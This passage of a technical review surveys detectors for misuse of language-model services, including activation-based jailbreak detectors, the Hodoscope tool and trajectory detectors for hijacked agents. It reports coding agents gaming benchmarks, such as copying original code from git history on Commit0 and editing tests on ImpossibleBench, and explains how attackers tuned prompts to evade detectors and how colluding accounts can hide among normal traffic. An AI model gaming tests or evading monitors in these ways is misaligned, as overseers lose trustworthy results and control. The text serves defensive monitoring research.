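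In a live service, by contrast, if 100 of a day's million prompts are harmful, a batch of 1,000 will usually contain none and almost never more than one. Suppose a batch contains one harmful prompt, written in a home-made cipher. Its circle has to be large to reach the fifth-nearest prompt in the batch. But the rest of the batch is ordinary traffic, like the reference set, so a circle of any size around the cipher prompt will contain about as many reference prompts as other batch prompts. On average, its circle will contain five reference prompts, the same number expected for a request to shorten an email.

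This holds for any lone prompt, however strange, as long as the rest of the batch resembles the reference set. The batch measures then don't show whether the prompt is unusual, so T3 relies on the other two. The batch measures would help only if a batch contained more than k similar harmful prompts.

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 without the batch measures. On four test sets, its error rate was between 21% and 35%, compared with at most 1.6% for the full system. The higher range is a better guide to performance on isolated prompts, but it may still be optimistic. The full system's error rate on one of the four sets, RealToxicityPrompts, was 17–18% in the main results, well above the 1.6% maximum here, so the conditions of this experiment were probably easier. The paper doesn't report the same experiment on jailbreaks.

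### Recognising harm or recognising the dataset

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets. OffensEval's offensive texts are social media posts, while the safe texts are mainly instructions to an assistant. A detector that could distinguish posts from instructions would get a high AUROC even if it couldn't recognise offensive language. Scoring OffensEval's inoffensive posts with T3 would show how much this affects the results. If T3 flagged them nearly as often as the offensive ones, it would mainly be recognising social media posts.

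The same doubt applies to some of T3's best results. It had an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that violated policies on computer code or human resources, but the safe prompts were general instructions, so the detector may have responded partly to the subject rather than the violation. T3 also scored about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. That doesn't show whether it would also flag a harmless question in Japanese, and the earlier experiment with Swahili conversations gives reason to check.

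Building a better test is difficult because researchers assemble large collections from many sources, and a detector could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. For example, Hong and colleagues released a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and about 1.1 million benign prompts from 14.

One of T3's tests did use safe and harmful texts from the same dataset, and neither T3 nor any other method tested did significantly better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.5. The dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, pairs two responses to the same conversation, one that a human rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. They blame the results on the "safe" set, which contained toxic material such as lists of profanities. Many pairs also differed by little more than a phrase, and the cosine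 similarity between the two responses was above 0.95.

Both explanations are plausible, and HH-RLHF is an extreme test, since a rater can reject a response only because it is less helpful. T3 did much better than chance on OR-Bench, which also supplies both the safe and the toxic prompts, so style can't explain everything. But the failure does confirm that misuse in the reference set can hide more misuse. The paper's appendix also lists HH-RLHF among the sources of the usual safe set, which may have weakened T3's other results.

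Results were more encouraging for HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as study questions. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions becomes a question from a chemistry student who wants a reaction explained. T3, trained on 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly, separated 46 HILL attacks from 250 other Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, even though one would expect the attacks to fall among ordinary educational prompts. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that harmful intent still makes the wording unusual.

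But the same method generated all 46 attacks, so they may share phrases that Dolly's prompts lack. They can also be each other's neighbours in the batch. The experiment didn't include harmless questions written in the same style, so we can't tell whether T3 detected the harmful requests or just the study-question format, which real students also use.

### Detectors that read the model's activations

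Activations may show how a model processes a request as well as what the request looks like. Zhang and colleagues built a detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), that tracks a prompt's activations through all the layers of a model. It uses a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, so unlike T3 it needs examples of harmful prompts, though not of jailbreaks.

At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, their ranks run from 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than these ten, the ranks run from 31 to 40 and the average is 35.5.

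A harmless prompt tends to have a low average at every layer. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, so it often starts near the harmful prompts, then moves towards the harmless ones in later layers as the model begins to treat it as acceptable. An isolation forest trained on the layer-by-layer averages of harmless prompts flags prompts whose averages don't fit the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK against ten kinds of jailbreak on four open models. Its mean AUROC was 0.94, while the averages for seven other detectors ranged from 0.38 to 0.90 across detectors and models. They also tested attackers who had full access to both the model and the detector. These attackers searched by computer for text that made the model comply while lowering the detector's score. The table shows the share of attacks caught, with each threshold set for a false positive rate of about 5%.

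| Detector | Ordinary attack, Llama 2 | Tuned attack, Llama 2 | Tuned attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The first three detectors compare activations from selected layers with a fixed pattern or boundary. GradSafe uses gradients, which show how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its output. None of the four uses a density score. A density score based on a single layer would probably be just as easy to evade, because an attacker could use the same search to move a prompt closer to harmless ones. An operator can make evasion harder by keeping the model and the detector private.

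MTK is harder to attack because its ranks change in jumps, which the search can't follow smoothly. The attackers had to target a substitute, such as the distance to the harmless reference prompts. In one setting, this reduced detection to 29%, but only 21% of those prompts got a harmful answer from the model. A search designed to work with ranks might do better.

The AUROC may be lower than 0.94 elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues drew the reference prompts from other datasets, the mean fell to 0.88. Differences in dataset style may again have raised the score, because all the jailbreaks started from AdvBench requests, while the harmless test prompts came from OR-Bench and ToxicChat, a collection of prompts people had sent to a public chatbot. AdvBench also supplied about a third of the harmful reference prompts, so the bank may have contained the same requests that the jailbreaks disguised.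 This overlap can't explain the whole result, because MTK still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.93 when all the harmful references came from a different dataset.

Activation and gradient detectors can also perform very differently from one model to another. GradSafe's average AUROC in the same study was 0.81 on Llama 2 but 0.38 on Vicuna, which is worse than guessing. Hong and colleagues independently tested GradSafe on five open models, using 100 harmful requests and 20 kinds of attack. Adding GradSafe reduced the share of harmful answers by an average of only 1.3 percentage points.

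## What has been caught among agent actions

The best-documented cases are of coding agents cheating on tests. Reviewers caught them with Hodoscope, a tool that Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in April 2026. Hodoscope highlights actions that are common in one group of agents and rare in the others, whereas an outlier score picks out points with few neighbours.

### How Hodoscope works

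A group can be all of a model's runs, or only its runs on one kind of task. Hodoscope splits each trajectory into actions and has a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. For example, a command that prints 21 lines of a file from the web framework Django becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The summaries must leave out file and library names and describe failed actions as failures.

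An embedding model then turns each summary into 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE reduces these to two, to place each action on a flat map, and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The program temporarily adds copies of points from the smaller groups so that a large group doesn't dominate the map.

The program next runs a kernel density estimate on the map for each group separately. The density difference for group g at a point p is

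Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_g′(p)

Here f_g(p) is the group's own density at p, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers all the other groups. Suppose three models have densities of 0.12, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point. The last two average 0.02, so the difference for the first model is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, which means it acts this way far more often than the other two. If the model took a strange action only once, its density there might be 0.002 and the others' zero, so the difference would be 0.002.

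A reviewer opens the map in a web browser and picks a group. Areas where the group is overrepresented turn red, and clicking on a point brings up the original tool call. Reviewers who prefer a list can read the actions in order of this score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

The weight runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the density difference. Multiplying it by the distance to the nearest listed action keeps near-copies from filling the list. For example, an action with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 1 scores 0.9 and is listed before one with a weight of 0.2 at a distance of 3, which scores 0.6. Once the first action is listed, a near-copy with the same weight at a distance of 0.1 scores only 0.09, so the more distant action comes next.

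Summarising and embedding about 11,900 actions cost roughly $35. At that rate, a service with a million agent actions a day would pay about $3,000 daily, though cheaper models would cost less. Standard t-SNE also has to place all the points together, so the method suits audits of past runs better than checks on each action before it takes effect.

### Copied answers on Commit0

Commit0 is a test that gives an agent a real software library with most of the code removed and asks it to write the missing parts. The test left the library's history in place, so an agent could list earlier versions with "git log", open the original code and copy it. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on this test and noticed that history commands formed an unusually dense cluster for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. When they read a few actions from the cluster, they saw the model find and copy the original code.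 OpenHands, whose index of coding agents supplied the trajectories, adds that MiniMax-M2.5 completed its tasks unusually quickly.

The maintainers then removed the history and scored the models again. Five models did worse:

| Model | Score before the fix | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
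| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All ten scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the test probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and each of the others lost two. Agents' results vary between runs, so chance could explain some of the two-task losses. Chance is a much less likely explanation for MiniMax-M2.5's loss, and its running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the fix.

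Zhong and colleagues also tried Hodoscope on two tests where the cheating was already known. They first compared GPT-5's actions on ImpossibleBench, the collection of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, with its actions on the original, solvable versions. Several clusters appeared, including edits to the tests, special cases written to satisfy a particular test, and hidden variables that changed a function's answer when the test called it again. In the faulty SWE-bench setup, they compared iQuest-Coder-V1, the model that had copied official fixes, with four other models.

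The three tests contained over 63,000 actions in total. Each investigation took less than ten minutes of reading and at most 12 actions. But the reviewers had built the tool themselves, so someone new to it might need longer.

### How soon a reviewer meets the first case

To measure this more carefully, Zhong and colleagues wrote simple rules that recognise clear cases of cheating, such as any edit to a test file, and recorded the position of the first match in the reading list. The table gives the average position over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions, with the standard deviation where the paper reports one.

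| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Hodoscope with weaker models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Density within the group, no comparison | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Spread alone | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| HDBSCAN fitted to the other groups | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
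| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

Cheating made up 17.3% of the target model's actions on Commit0, 3.3% on SWE-bench and 1.1% on ImpossibleBench. The results for random order are about what these shares predict. On Commit0, for example, someone reading in random order should find the first case at around the sixth action. Hodoscope surfaced the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than random order did.

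Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where removing them moved the first case from 3rd to 31st. Without them, actions probably cluster by project, because the text is full of file and function names. Model quality mattered much less. GPT-4o-mini and an OpenAI embedding model, both from 2024, did about as well as the newer models that Hodoscope uses by default.

Comparing groups helped most on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest. On Commit0, cheating was so common that a reviewer who started with the model's most frequent kinds of action found a case immediately.

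These positions understate the work of a real audit because each list covers only the group already known to contain the cheating. An auditor who didn't know which of Commit0's 15 models to suspect might read the first four actions for each, or 60 in all. Someone reading actions in random order wouldn't know which model to suspect either, so the relative saving should still hold.

The positions also show only when a case appears on the list, and a reviewer who reaches it may not recognise it. On SWE-bench, the rule counts every "git log" or "git show" command as a case, and a reviewer who saw only one could easily take it for normal work. The map helps because the reviewer can see that other models rarely do the same thing.

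### Why looking for isolated actions did badly

The "spread alone" row of the table matters most for density-based flagging. This order ignores density and always picks the action furthest from everything already on the list, so it favours isolated points and the edges of the map. It did worse than random order because the cheating formed a dense cluster within its own group. After picking one action from a tight cluster, the spread-alone order moves elsewhere because the other members are too close to that action, whereas random order keeps drawing from the cluster in proportion to its size. On Commit0, the first 20 actions included an average of 1.2 cases of cheating in the spread-alone order, 3.3 in random order and 5.6 with Hodoscope.

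The paper's text says that spread alone did worse than random order on two of the three tests, but the paper's table shows it did worse on all three. The table is probably right, because spread alone also found fewer cases than random order in the first 20 actions on all three tests. Results varied so much between runs that the gap on any single test could be due to chance. The tests together give stronger evidence, since spread alone did worse in every comparison.

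This is only indirect evidence about kNN or LOF, because spread alone is not an outlier score. The HDBSCAN comparison is closer to the method in the earlier sections. Zhong and colleagues fitted HDBSCAN to the other models' actions as a reference set, then ranked the target model's actions by how weakly they belonged to the resulting clusters. The cheating actions therefore could not make one another look normal by counting as neighbours.

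This ranking did worse than Hodoscope on all three tests, and much worse than random order on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues used the right answers to choose the minimum cluster size for each test, which an operator couldn't do. They attribute the weakness to the fact that the ranking doesn't separate one-off oddities from patterns that the model repeats. An agent can do many harmless things that no other agent does, and these can rank above the cheating.

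An operator could try combining the two approaches by scoring an agent's actions against other agents' actions, grouping the flagged ones, and reading the largest groups first. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this combination, and they didn't run kNN or LOF on the full 3,072-dimensional embeddings. All their methods used the two-dimensional map, which distorts some distances, so scores computed on the full embeddings might rank the actions quite differently.

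### Where a language-model judge fits in

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the "git log" command routine, but it had only that one action to assess. Its answer was reasonable because programmers often look through a project's history. The strongest evidence of cheating was that iQuest-Coder-V1 looked through the history much more often than other models, which a single action can't show.

That judge detected the exploit when given a description of it, so using Hodoscope to find new kinds of cheating and then describing them to judges seems a natural next step. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench by adding six examples to the instructions of four judges, which already told them to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests.

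| Judge | AUROC, before and after | Cheating caught at a 5% false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 → 0.684 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 → 0.712 | 36.3% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 → 0.907 | 70.6% → 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 → 0.926 | 86.0% → 58.0% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 but made the best judge much worse. A strong model may already recognise these kinds of cheating and then focus too much on the examples. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose the most, but it still caught nothing at the stricter threshold. The test used only one set of examples, and a different set might work better. An operator should still check a judge on known cases before and after changing its instructions.

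### What a comparison between groups can miss

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and the misbehaviour has to be more common in one of them. If all 15 models on Commit0 had copied the original code equally often, the density difference would have been zero. A company that runs a single agent could compare this month's actions with last month's, or one customer's tasks with another's, but this would reveal a problem only if it were more common on one side.

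Clustering can also miss something that happens only once. If an agent sends a customer list to an outside address in a single run, that action won't form a visible cluster. An ordinary outlier score is more likely to catch it, at least if the embedding captures what is odd about the upload. An operator who cares about both single incidents and repeated behavior therefore has reason to use both methods.

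Cheating in these tests was also far more common than most operators would expect misuse to be. Even on ImpossibleBench, 1.1% of the target group's actions involved cheating, about a hundred times the share of harmful prompts in the earlier example. All three tests involved coding agents taking shortcuts, not attackers trying to avoid notice.

### Three detectors that check whole trajectories

Other researchers have built detectors that judge a whole trajectory without comparing groups of agents. Three of them, Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and TraceAegis, report good results, but each needs more preparation than a density score. Most of the evidence also comes from anomalies that the researchers or a language model created.

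In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried the simplest approach, averaging the embeddings of a trajectory's steps and looking for outliers. The test set had 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 anomalous ones, made by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal trajectories. An isolation forest had a precision of 0.43 and a one-class SVM 0.45. Since about 46% of the trajectories were anomalous, flagging them at random would have been about as precise. The few wrong steps probably had little effect on the average.

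Trajectory Guard replaces the average with a neural network trained on 5,752 normal trajectories. One part of the network learns which plans fit which tasks, and another learns to reconstruct normal sequences of steps. A plan that doesn't suit its task, or that the network reconstructs poorly, gets a high score. On the GPT-5 anomalies, its F1 score was 0.88 for one collection and 0.94 for the other. (F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of anomalies caught, and is 1 when both are perfect.) It takes 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a graphics processor, while the language-model judges in the same study took more than 500.

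Advani also ran it on 3,802 attacks from RAS-Eval and 184 failures of multi-agent systems, and it caught 86% of the attacks and 92% of the failures. These tests included no normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The network may flag trajectories from an unfamiliar source whether or not anything is wrong. The normal RAS-Eval sessions that Zavrak used would have allowed a fuller test.

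In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on labelled examples of good and bad trajectories. To make the bad ones, they altered one step of a correct trajectory and had another model continue from the error. The errors include faulty reasoning, pointless loops and carrying on after a task is finished, but not attacks. TrajAD had an F1 score of 0.82, averaged over normal and anomalous trajectories. It also identified the exact step and described the error adequately in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the same model without this training.

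Knowing which step went wrong lets the operator return the agent to the point just before the error instead of restarting the task. But TrajAD's advantage over general models may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because the models it was compared with had at most 8 billion parameters. *TripletAD* (2026) cites accuracies of up to 73.9% for the strongest language-model judges at finding the faulty step in text trajectories. That figure comes from another benchmark with a different measure, so it isn't directly comparable.

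*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach closer to written rules. It uses an agent's normal tool calls to work out which tools follow which, and has a language model write conditions for each short sequence. For a hospital agent, it might learn that the agent looks up a patient's symptoms before choosing a department, and that knee and arm pain lead to orthopaedics. It would then flag a trajectory in which the agent chose the department first or sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat clinic.

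The table compares the three detectors.

| | Trajectory Guard | TrajAD | TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Thousands of normal trajectories, plus some anomalies to set the threshold | Tens of thousands of labelled trajectories, half of them anomalous | Normal tool calls from each agent, and a language model to write and check the rules |
| Anomalies in the main test | Synthetic: GPT-5 inserted wrong steps | Synthetic: one altered step, with a model writing the rest | Constructed: abnormal requests and tool responses for two simulated agents |
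| Main result | F1 of 0.88–0.94 | F1 of 0.82; exact error found in 54% of cases | F1 of 0.74–0.97, depending on the language model |
| Other evidence | Caught 86% of staged attacks and 92% of recorded failures, with no normal trajectories | F1 of 0.83 on a kind of task left out of training, also with synthetic errors | Caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in a company's own system |

The company test is the closest of these to real use. The agent searched for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages, and the company's security testers planted changes such as making it write its report before running its checks. Liu, Ruan and colleagues don't say how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged in that test. An agent with fixed stages is also an easy case because any new order of steps is suspicious, whereas a general assistant routinely takes harmless steps in a new order.

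### Why these scores may not carry over

In all three main tests, about half the trajectories were anomalous, which makes precision look far better than it would be in practice. Trajectory Guard's published figures imply that it flagged about 5% of normal trajectories. At that rate, if one trajectory in 1,000 were anomalous, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations, including those of all three detectors, and found the same weakness across the field. In test sets with both normal and anomalous items, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the items, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations included no test on data from a second source.

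They then trained their own detectors to measure the effect. These classifiers learned from labelled attacks rather than scoring density, and the experiments didn't include the three detectors above. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. Its precision fell from 11.7% with ordinary harmless sessions alone to 3.9% with harmless sessions chosen to be difficult.

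Detectors did even worse when moved to a second benchmark. Five kinds of detector trained on synthetic trajectories from a collection called AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. When Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested a word-counting detector within AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.996, largely because five fixed phrases from the benchmark's attacks appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the normal ones. An attacker who used other words would probably get past this detector.

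Unfamiliar tools also made detection less reliable. One detector, which embedded every step much as a density detector would, flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions when the tools were familiar. On three new kinds of work with entirely new tools, it flagged between 5% and 11% of harmless sessions. On two others, its threshold let many attacks through, and it caught only 35% and 62% of them. When an agent gets new tools, a threshold set on old traffic can therefore flag too many harmless sessions or miss too many attacks, and the operator won't know which without checking.

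Meta's AlignmentCheck, a language-model judge, held up better. It uses a model to check whether each action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Without training on either benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But with Llama 3.3 and its standard alert rule, it flagged 17% of normal runs. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about nine false alarms for every hijacked run it caught.

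## Coordinated groups that look like normal traffic

Fifty accounts run by one person can avoid being flagged by a density score in two ways. Their prompts can be unusual but similar to one another, so that each has close neighbours within the group. They can also resemble everyday requests, so that their close neighbours include real users' prompts. An operator can often find the unusual group by changing k or the score, but no choice of k will reveal a group whose prompts look like everyday requests.

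### How a tight group hides itself

The worked example for LOF had points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the point at 10 scored 5.0 with k set to 2. If two more points arrive at 11 and 12, the two nearest neighbours of the point at 10 are 1 and 2 units away instead of 7 and 8. Its LOF falls to 0.875, so it looks more ordinary than the points at 0 to 3.

| Point | LOF, k = 2 | LOF, k = 3 | LOF, k = 4 |
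|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 1.81 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 1.33 | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 0.875 | 1.81 | 1.04 |

With k at 3, each point in the new group of three has to count one neighbour from outside the group, at least seven units away, and all three score 1.81. With k at 4, they go undetected again. The ordinary group has only four members, so each of them also has to count a neighbour from across the gap, and the two groups look equally sparse.

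Each point in a tight group of m points has m − 1 others close to it. If k is smaller than m, the point's k nearest neighbours can all come from the group, in which case its score reflects only distances inside the group. To expose the group, k has to be at least m but smaller than the number of points in the ordinary groups nearby.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, prove a lemma about this. They consider a small cluster of outliers and a larger set of ordinary points, with the same average spacing inside each and a wider gap between them. While k is too small, the outliers and the ordinary points have the same expected LOF, about 1. The lemma requires k to exceed the size of the cluster, but the example shows that an equal k is already enough, because a point doesn't count as its own neighbour. With that adjustment, their calculation gives each member of the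 cluster a score of about

LOF ≈ (m − 1)/k + ((k − m + 1)/k) × (Δ/c)

Here Δ is the average reachability distance of a point in the cluster and c is that of an ordinary point. A companion is as sparse as the point, so it contributes 1 to the average, while each outside neighbour contributes Δ/c. In the example, m and k are both 3, Δ is 8 and c is 7/3, so the average is 1.81.

The formula also implies that k has to be well above the size of the group. Suppose 50 accounts each send one prompt in the same cipher, and Δ is five times c. With k at 50, each prompt scores only 1.08, which no reviewer would notice. With k at 100, it scores 3.04. If each account sends ten prompts, the group has 500 members and k has to be well above 500.

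A large k makes harmless small groups stand out too. In the same paper, Ding and colleagues generated artificial populations of two groups with 1,000 members each, then altered one group so that it split into many small subgroups. LOF flagged more and more harmless members of those subgroups, and eventually no one from the other group. This happened even with k at 10 or 20, the values that gave the best overall results. A k of 100 would presumably do the same to harmless groups of several dozen.

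A clean, fixed reference set avoids masking without a larger k, but only until the operator adds the group's prompts to the set.

### Scores designed for small clusters

Talagala and colleagues' stray algorithm lists the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, finds the largest jump from one distance to the next, and uses the distance just after that jump as the outlier score. With k = 3, the distances for the point at 10 are 1, 2 and 7. The largest jump is from 2 to 7, so the point scores 7. The points at 11 and 12 score 8 and 9, while no ordinary point can score more than 3.

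The group is much easier to see this way than with LOF, but the result still depends on k. With k at 4, the ordinary points also have neighbors across the gap and score between 7 and 10, so the two groups look alike again. Talagala and colleagues interpret k as the size at which a small cluster starts to count as normal. They tested the algorithm mainly on artificial points on a plane. In one test, with k at 10, it found a group of five anomalies that an older algorithm had missed.

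McCatch doesn't use k at all. As Sánchez Vinces, Cordeiro and Faloutsos explain in *MCCATCH* (2024), it draws a growing circle around each point and counts the points inside. For the point at 10, the count is 1 until the radius reaches 1, then 2 until the radius reaches 2, then 3 until the radius reaches 7. A stretch where the count stays the same is called a plateau. The plateau at 3 shows that the point belongs to a group of three, and its length, 5, is roughly the gap between that group and everything else. (McCatch tries only 15 radii by default, each twice the last, so it measures the gap roughly.)

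The program calculates a cut-off from the data, then flags a point if its distance to its nearest neighbour, or its group's distance to the nearest point outside it, exceeds that cut-off. It ignores groups that contain more than 10% of the data, since a group that large is presumably normal. That rule would exclude both groups in a set of seven points, but it makes more sense with thousands. When two groups are equally isolated, the smaller one ranks higher.

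Sánchez Vinces and colleagues ran McCatch on 222,000 records of network connections, and it found a cluster of 30 confirmed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server so that nobody else can use it. The run took about three minutes on an ordinary desktop. A reviewer would get one entry for the cluster instead of 30.

On a service that receives a million prompts a day, the 10% limit would allow groups of up to 100,000 prompts. The list would probably include many harmless groups, such as a class working on the same assignment or a company using its own template. An operator could lower the limit, but both stray and McCatch also need an empty gap around a group to flag it.

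### When real users are the neighbours

Suppose fifty accounts send maths problems to an assistant, and their owner uses the answers to train a rival model. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, called distillation, is common and legitimate, but a company may forbid outsiders from doing it with its models. The problems from each account resemble homework that thousands of students send. Whether k is 20 or 2,000, most of their nearest neighbours are students' prompts, so they don't look unusual. A clean reference set doesn't help either, because it contains the same kind of homework.

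No single prompt or account in these groups looks wrong. The evidence, if there is any, is that fifty accounts follow the same pattern. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how well a company could detect such coordination from the prompts alone, without payment or network records that connect the accounts. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher.

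Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each IP address as an account. Khilar designed the monitors using about a million user messages from 56 weeks, with the last 24 weeks used for testing, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks not used in the design. In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones. The colluding accounts sent about 1,640 prompts a week in total, or about 33 each, so none was unusually busy. An alarm counted as a catch only if the monitor raised it with the colluding accounts present and not without them.

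The monitor works in four steps:

- It embeds every prompt and summarises each account's prompts as a list of numbers, which shows the topics the account keeps returning to.
- It compares each account with the traffic of the previous four weeks, so that a popular topic doesn't count as unusual.
- It looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way.
- It scores that group and raises an alarm if the score is extreme compared with the groups it found in past weeks.

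One account that asks slightly more algebra questions than average is unremarkable, but if fifty accounts do so in the same way and in the same week, the pattern is much less likely to be a coincidence.

Khilar built three versions. The basic one gives more weight to accounts that differ strongly from normal traffic. The second ignores how far each account differs and compares only the direction of the difference. The third checks up to 20 candidate groups each week instead of one. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm in the 17 later weeks.

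| Added to an ordinary week | Basic | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 colluding accounts sending problems from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| 10 accounts running a maths benchmark (harmless) | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| 3 accounts running the same benchmark (harmless) | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| 50 accounts sending random prompts from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

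Monitors that score one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns in the earlier test weeks. The group monitors did far better, but they detect several accounts shifting to the same narrow topic, not distillation itself. As the second row shows, a customer who tests a model on a standard set of maths problems from ten accounts sets off the alarm as often as someone copying the model. In one run on the earlier weeks, the basic version caught 93% of campaigns that used the maths dataset, but only 1% of those that used a broad collection of everyday instructions.

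When the basic version raised an alarm in the earlier weeks, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12–31% of the 50 colluders. Reviewers could start with about 6 to 16 accounts but would need other evidence to find the rest.

The tests were also much easier than real monitoring. In the main tests on the development data, each week with a campaign had 101 to 364 accounts, and 50 of them (14% to 50%) were colluders. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or below, no monitor had both a low false alarm rate and a useful chance of detection.

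In larger populations, the true group of colluders still scored above the threshold, but the basic monitor no longer picked out the right accounts to score. Someone who already suspected those 50 accounts could have confirmed the suspicion. The version that checks many groups found the colluders more reliably, but only with thresholds chosen using the true labels. With thresholds an operator could set in practice, its false alarm rate was 5% instead of 1%.

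Campaigns were harder to detect when they mixed in ordinary prompts or built up slowly. But avoiding detection also made the collected answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers each campaign would collect. Training on 3,000 answers from the easily detected campaign raised the model's score on a maths test by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every monitor raised it by 4.4 points, 42% as much. The smaller gain amounts to 18 of 400 test problems, and the experiment used only one model and two training runs. Avoiding detection did not reduce the gain when the model already had the skill and only needed to learn the format of the answers.

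### Harmless groups set the limit

Ordinary users often act like a coordinated group. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software sends near-identical prompts from several accounts. A malicious campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week.

Khilar uses this to derive a limit on any test that uses only prompts. Let α be the highest acceptable false alarm rate, counted over weeks without a campaign. Let π be the share of those weeks in which a harmless group happens to behave exactly like the campaign. The test's power, its chance of raising an alarm when there is a campaign, is then at most α/π.

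With α at 1% and π at 5%, the alarm can detect at most 20% of campaigns. Out of 1,000 weeks without a campaign, 50 would contain a harmless group that behaves just as the colluders would. The operator accepts at most 10 false alarms in those 1,000 weeks, so even if all 10 fall in the 50 weeks with a harmless group, the alarm sounds in only 20% of them. A week with a real campaign looks the same as those 50, so the alarm sounds at most 20% of the time there too. The limit falls to 2% if a matching group appears in half of all weeks, and the formula sets no limit if one appears in fewer than 1%.

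Better embeddings or more computing power cannot raise this limit, because it applies to every possible test on the prompts. The operator can accept more false alarms or find evidence outside the prompts that distinguishes the two groups. The proof assumes that the two groups match exactly and that the harmless group is independent of the rest of that week's traffic. Real campaigns may not match exactly.

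Where there is a small difference, an operator can accumulate evidence over several weeks. If the weeks are independent and the campaign continues, the best possible test needs on average about

weeks = ln(1/α) / D

D measures how much the monitor's weekly scores differ with and without a campaign, and it is 0 if they don't differ. With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so a D of 0.5 means about nine weeks of watching. A D of 0.05 means about 92 weeks, and by then the campaign may have all the answers it needs.

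Checking a 1% threshold every week is faster, but in Khilar's later data, about a quarter of the runs without a campaign raised at least one false alarm within 16 weeks. With the basic monitor, a stricter procedure that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% took about three weeks to flag even obvious campaigns.

### Calibrating on whole weeks

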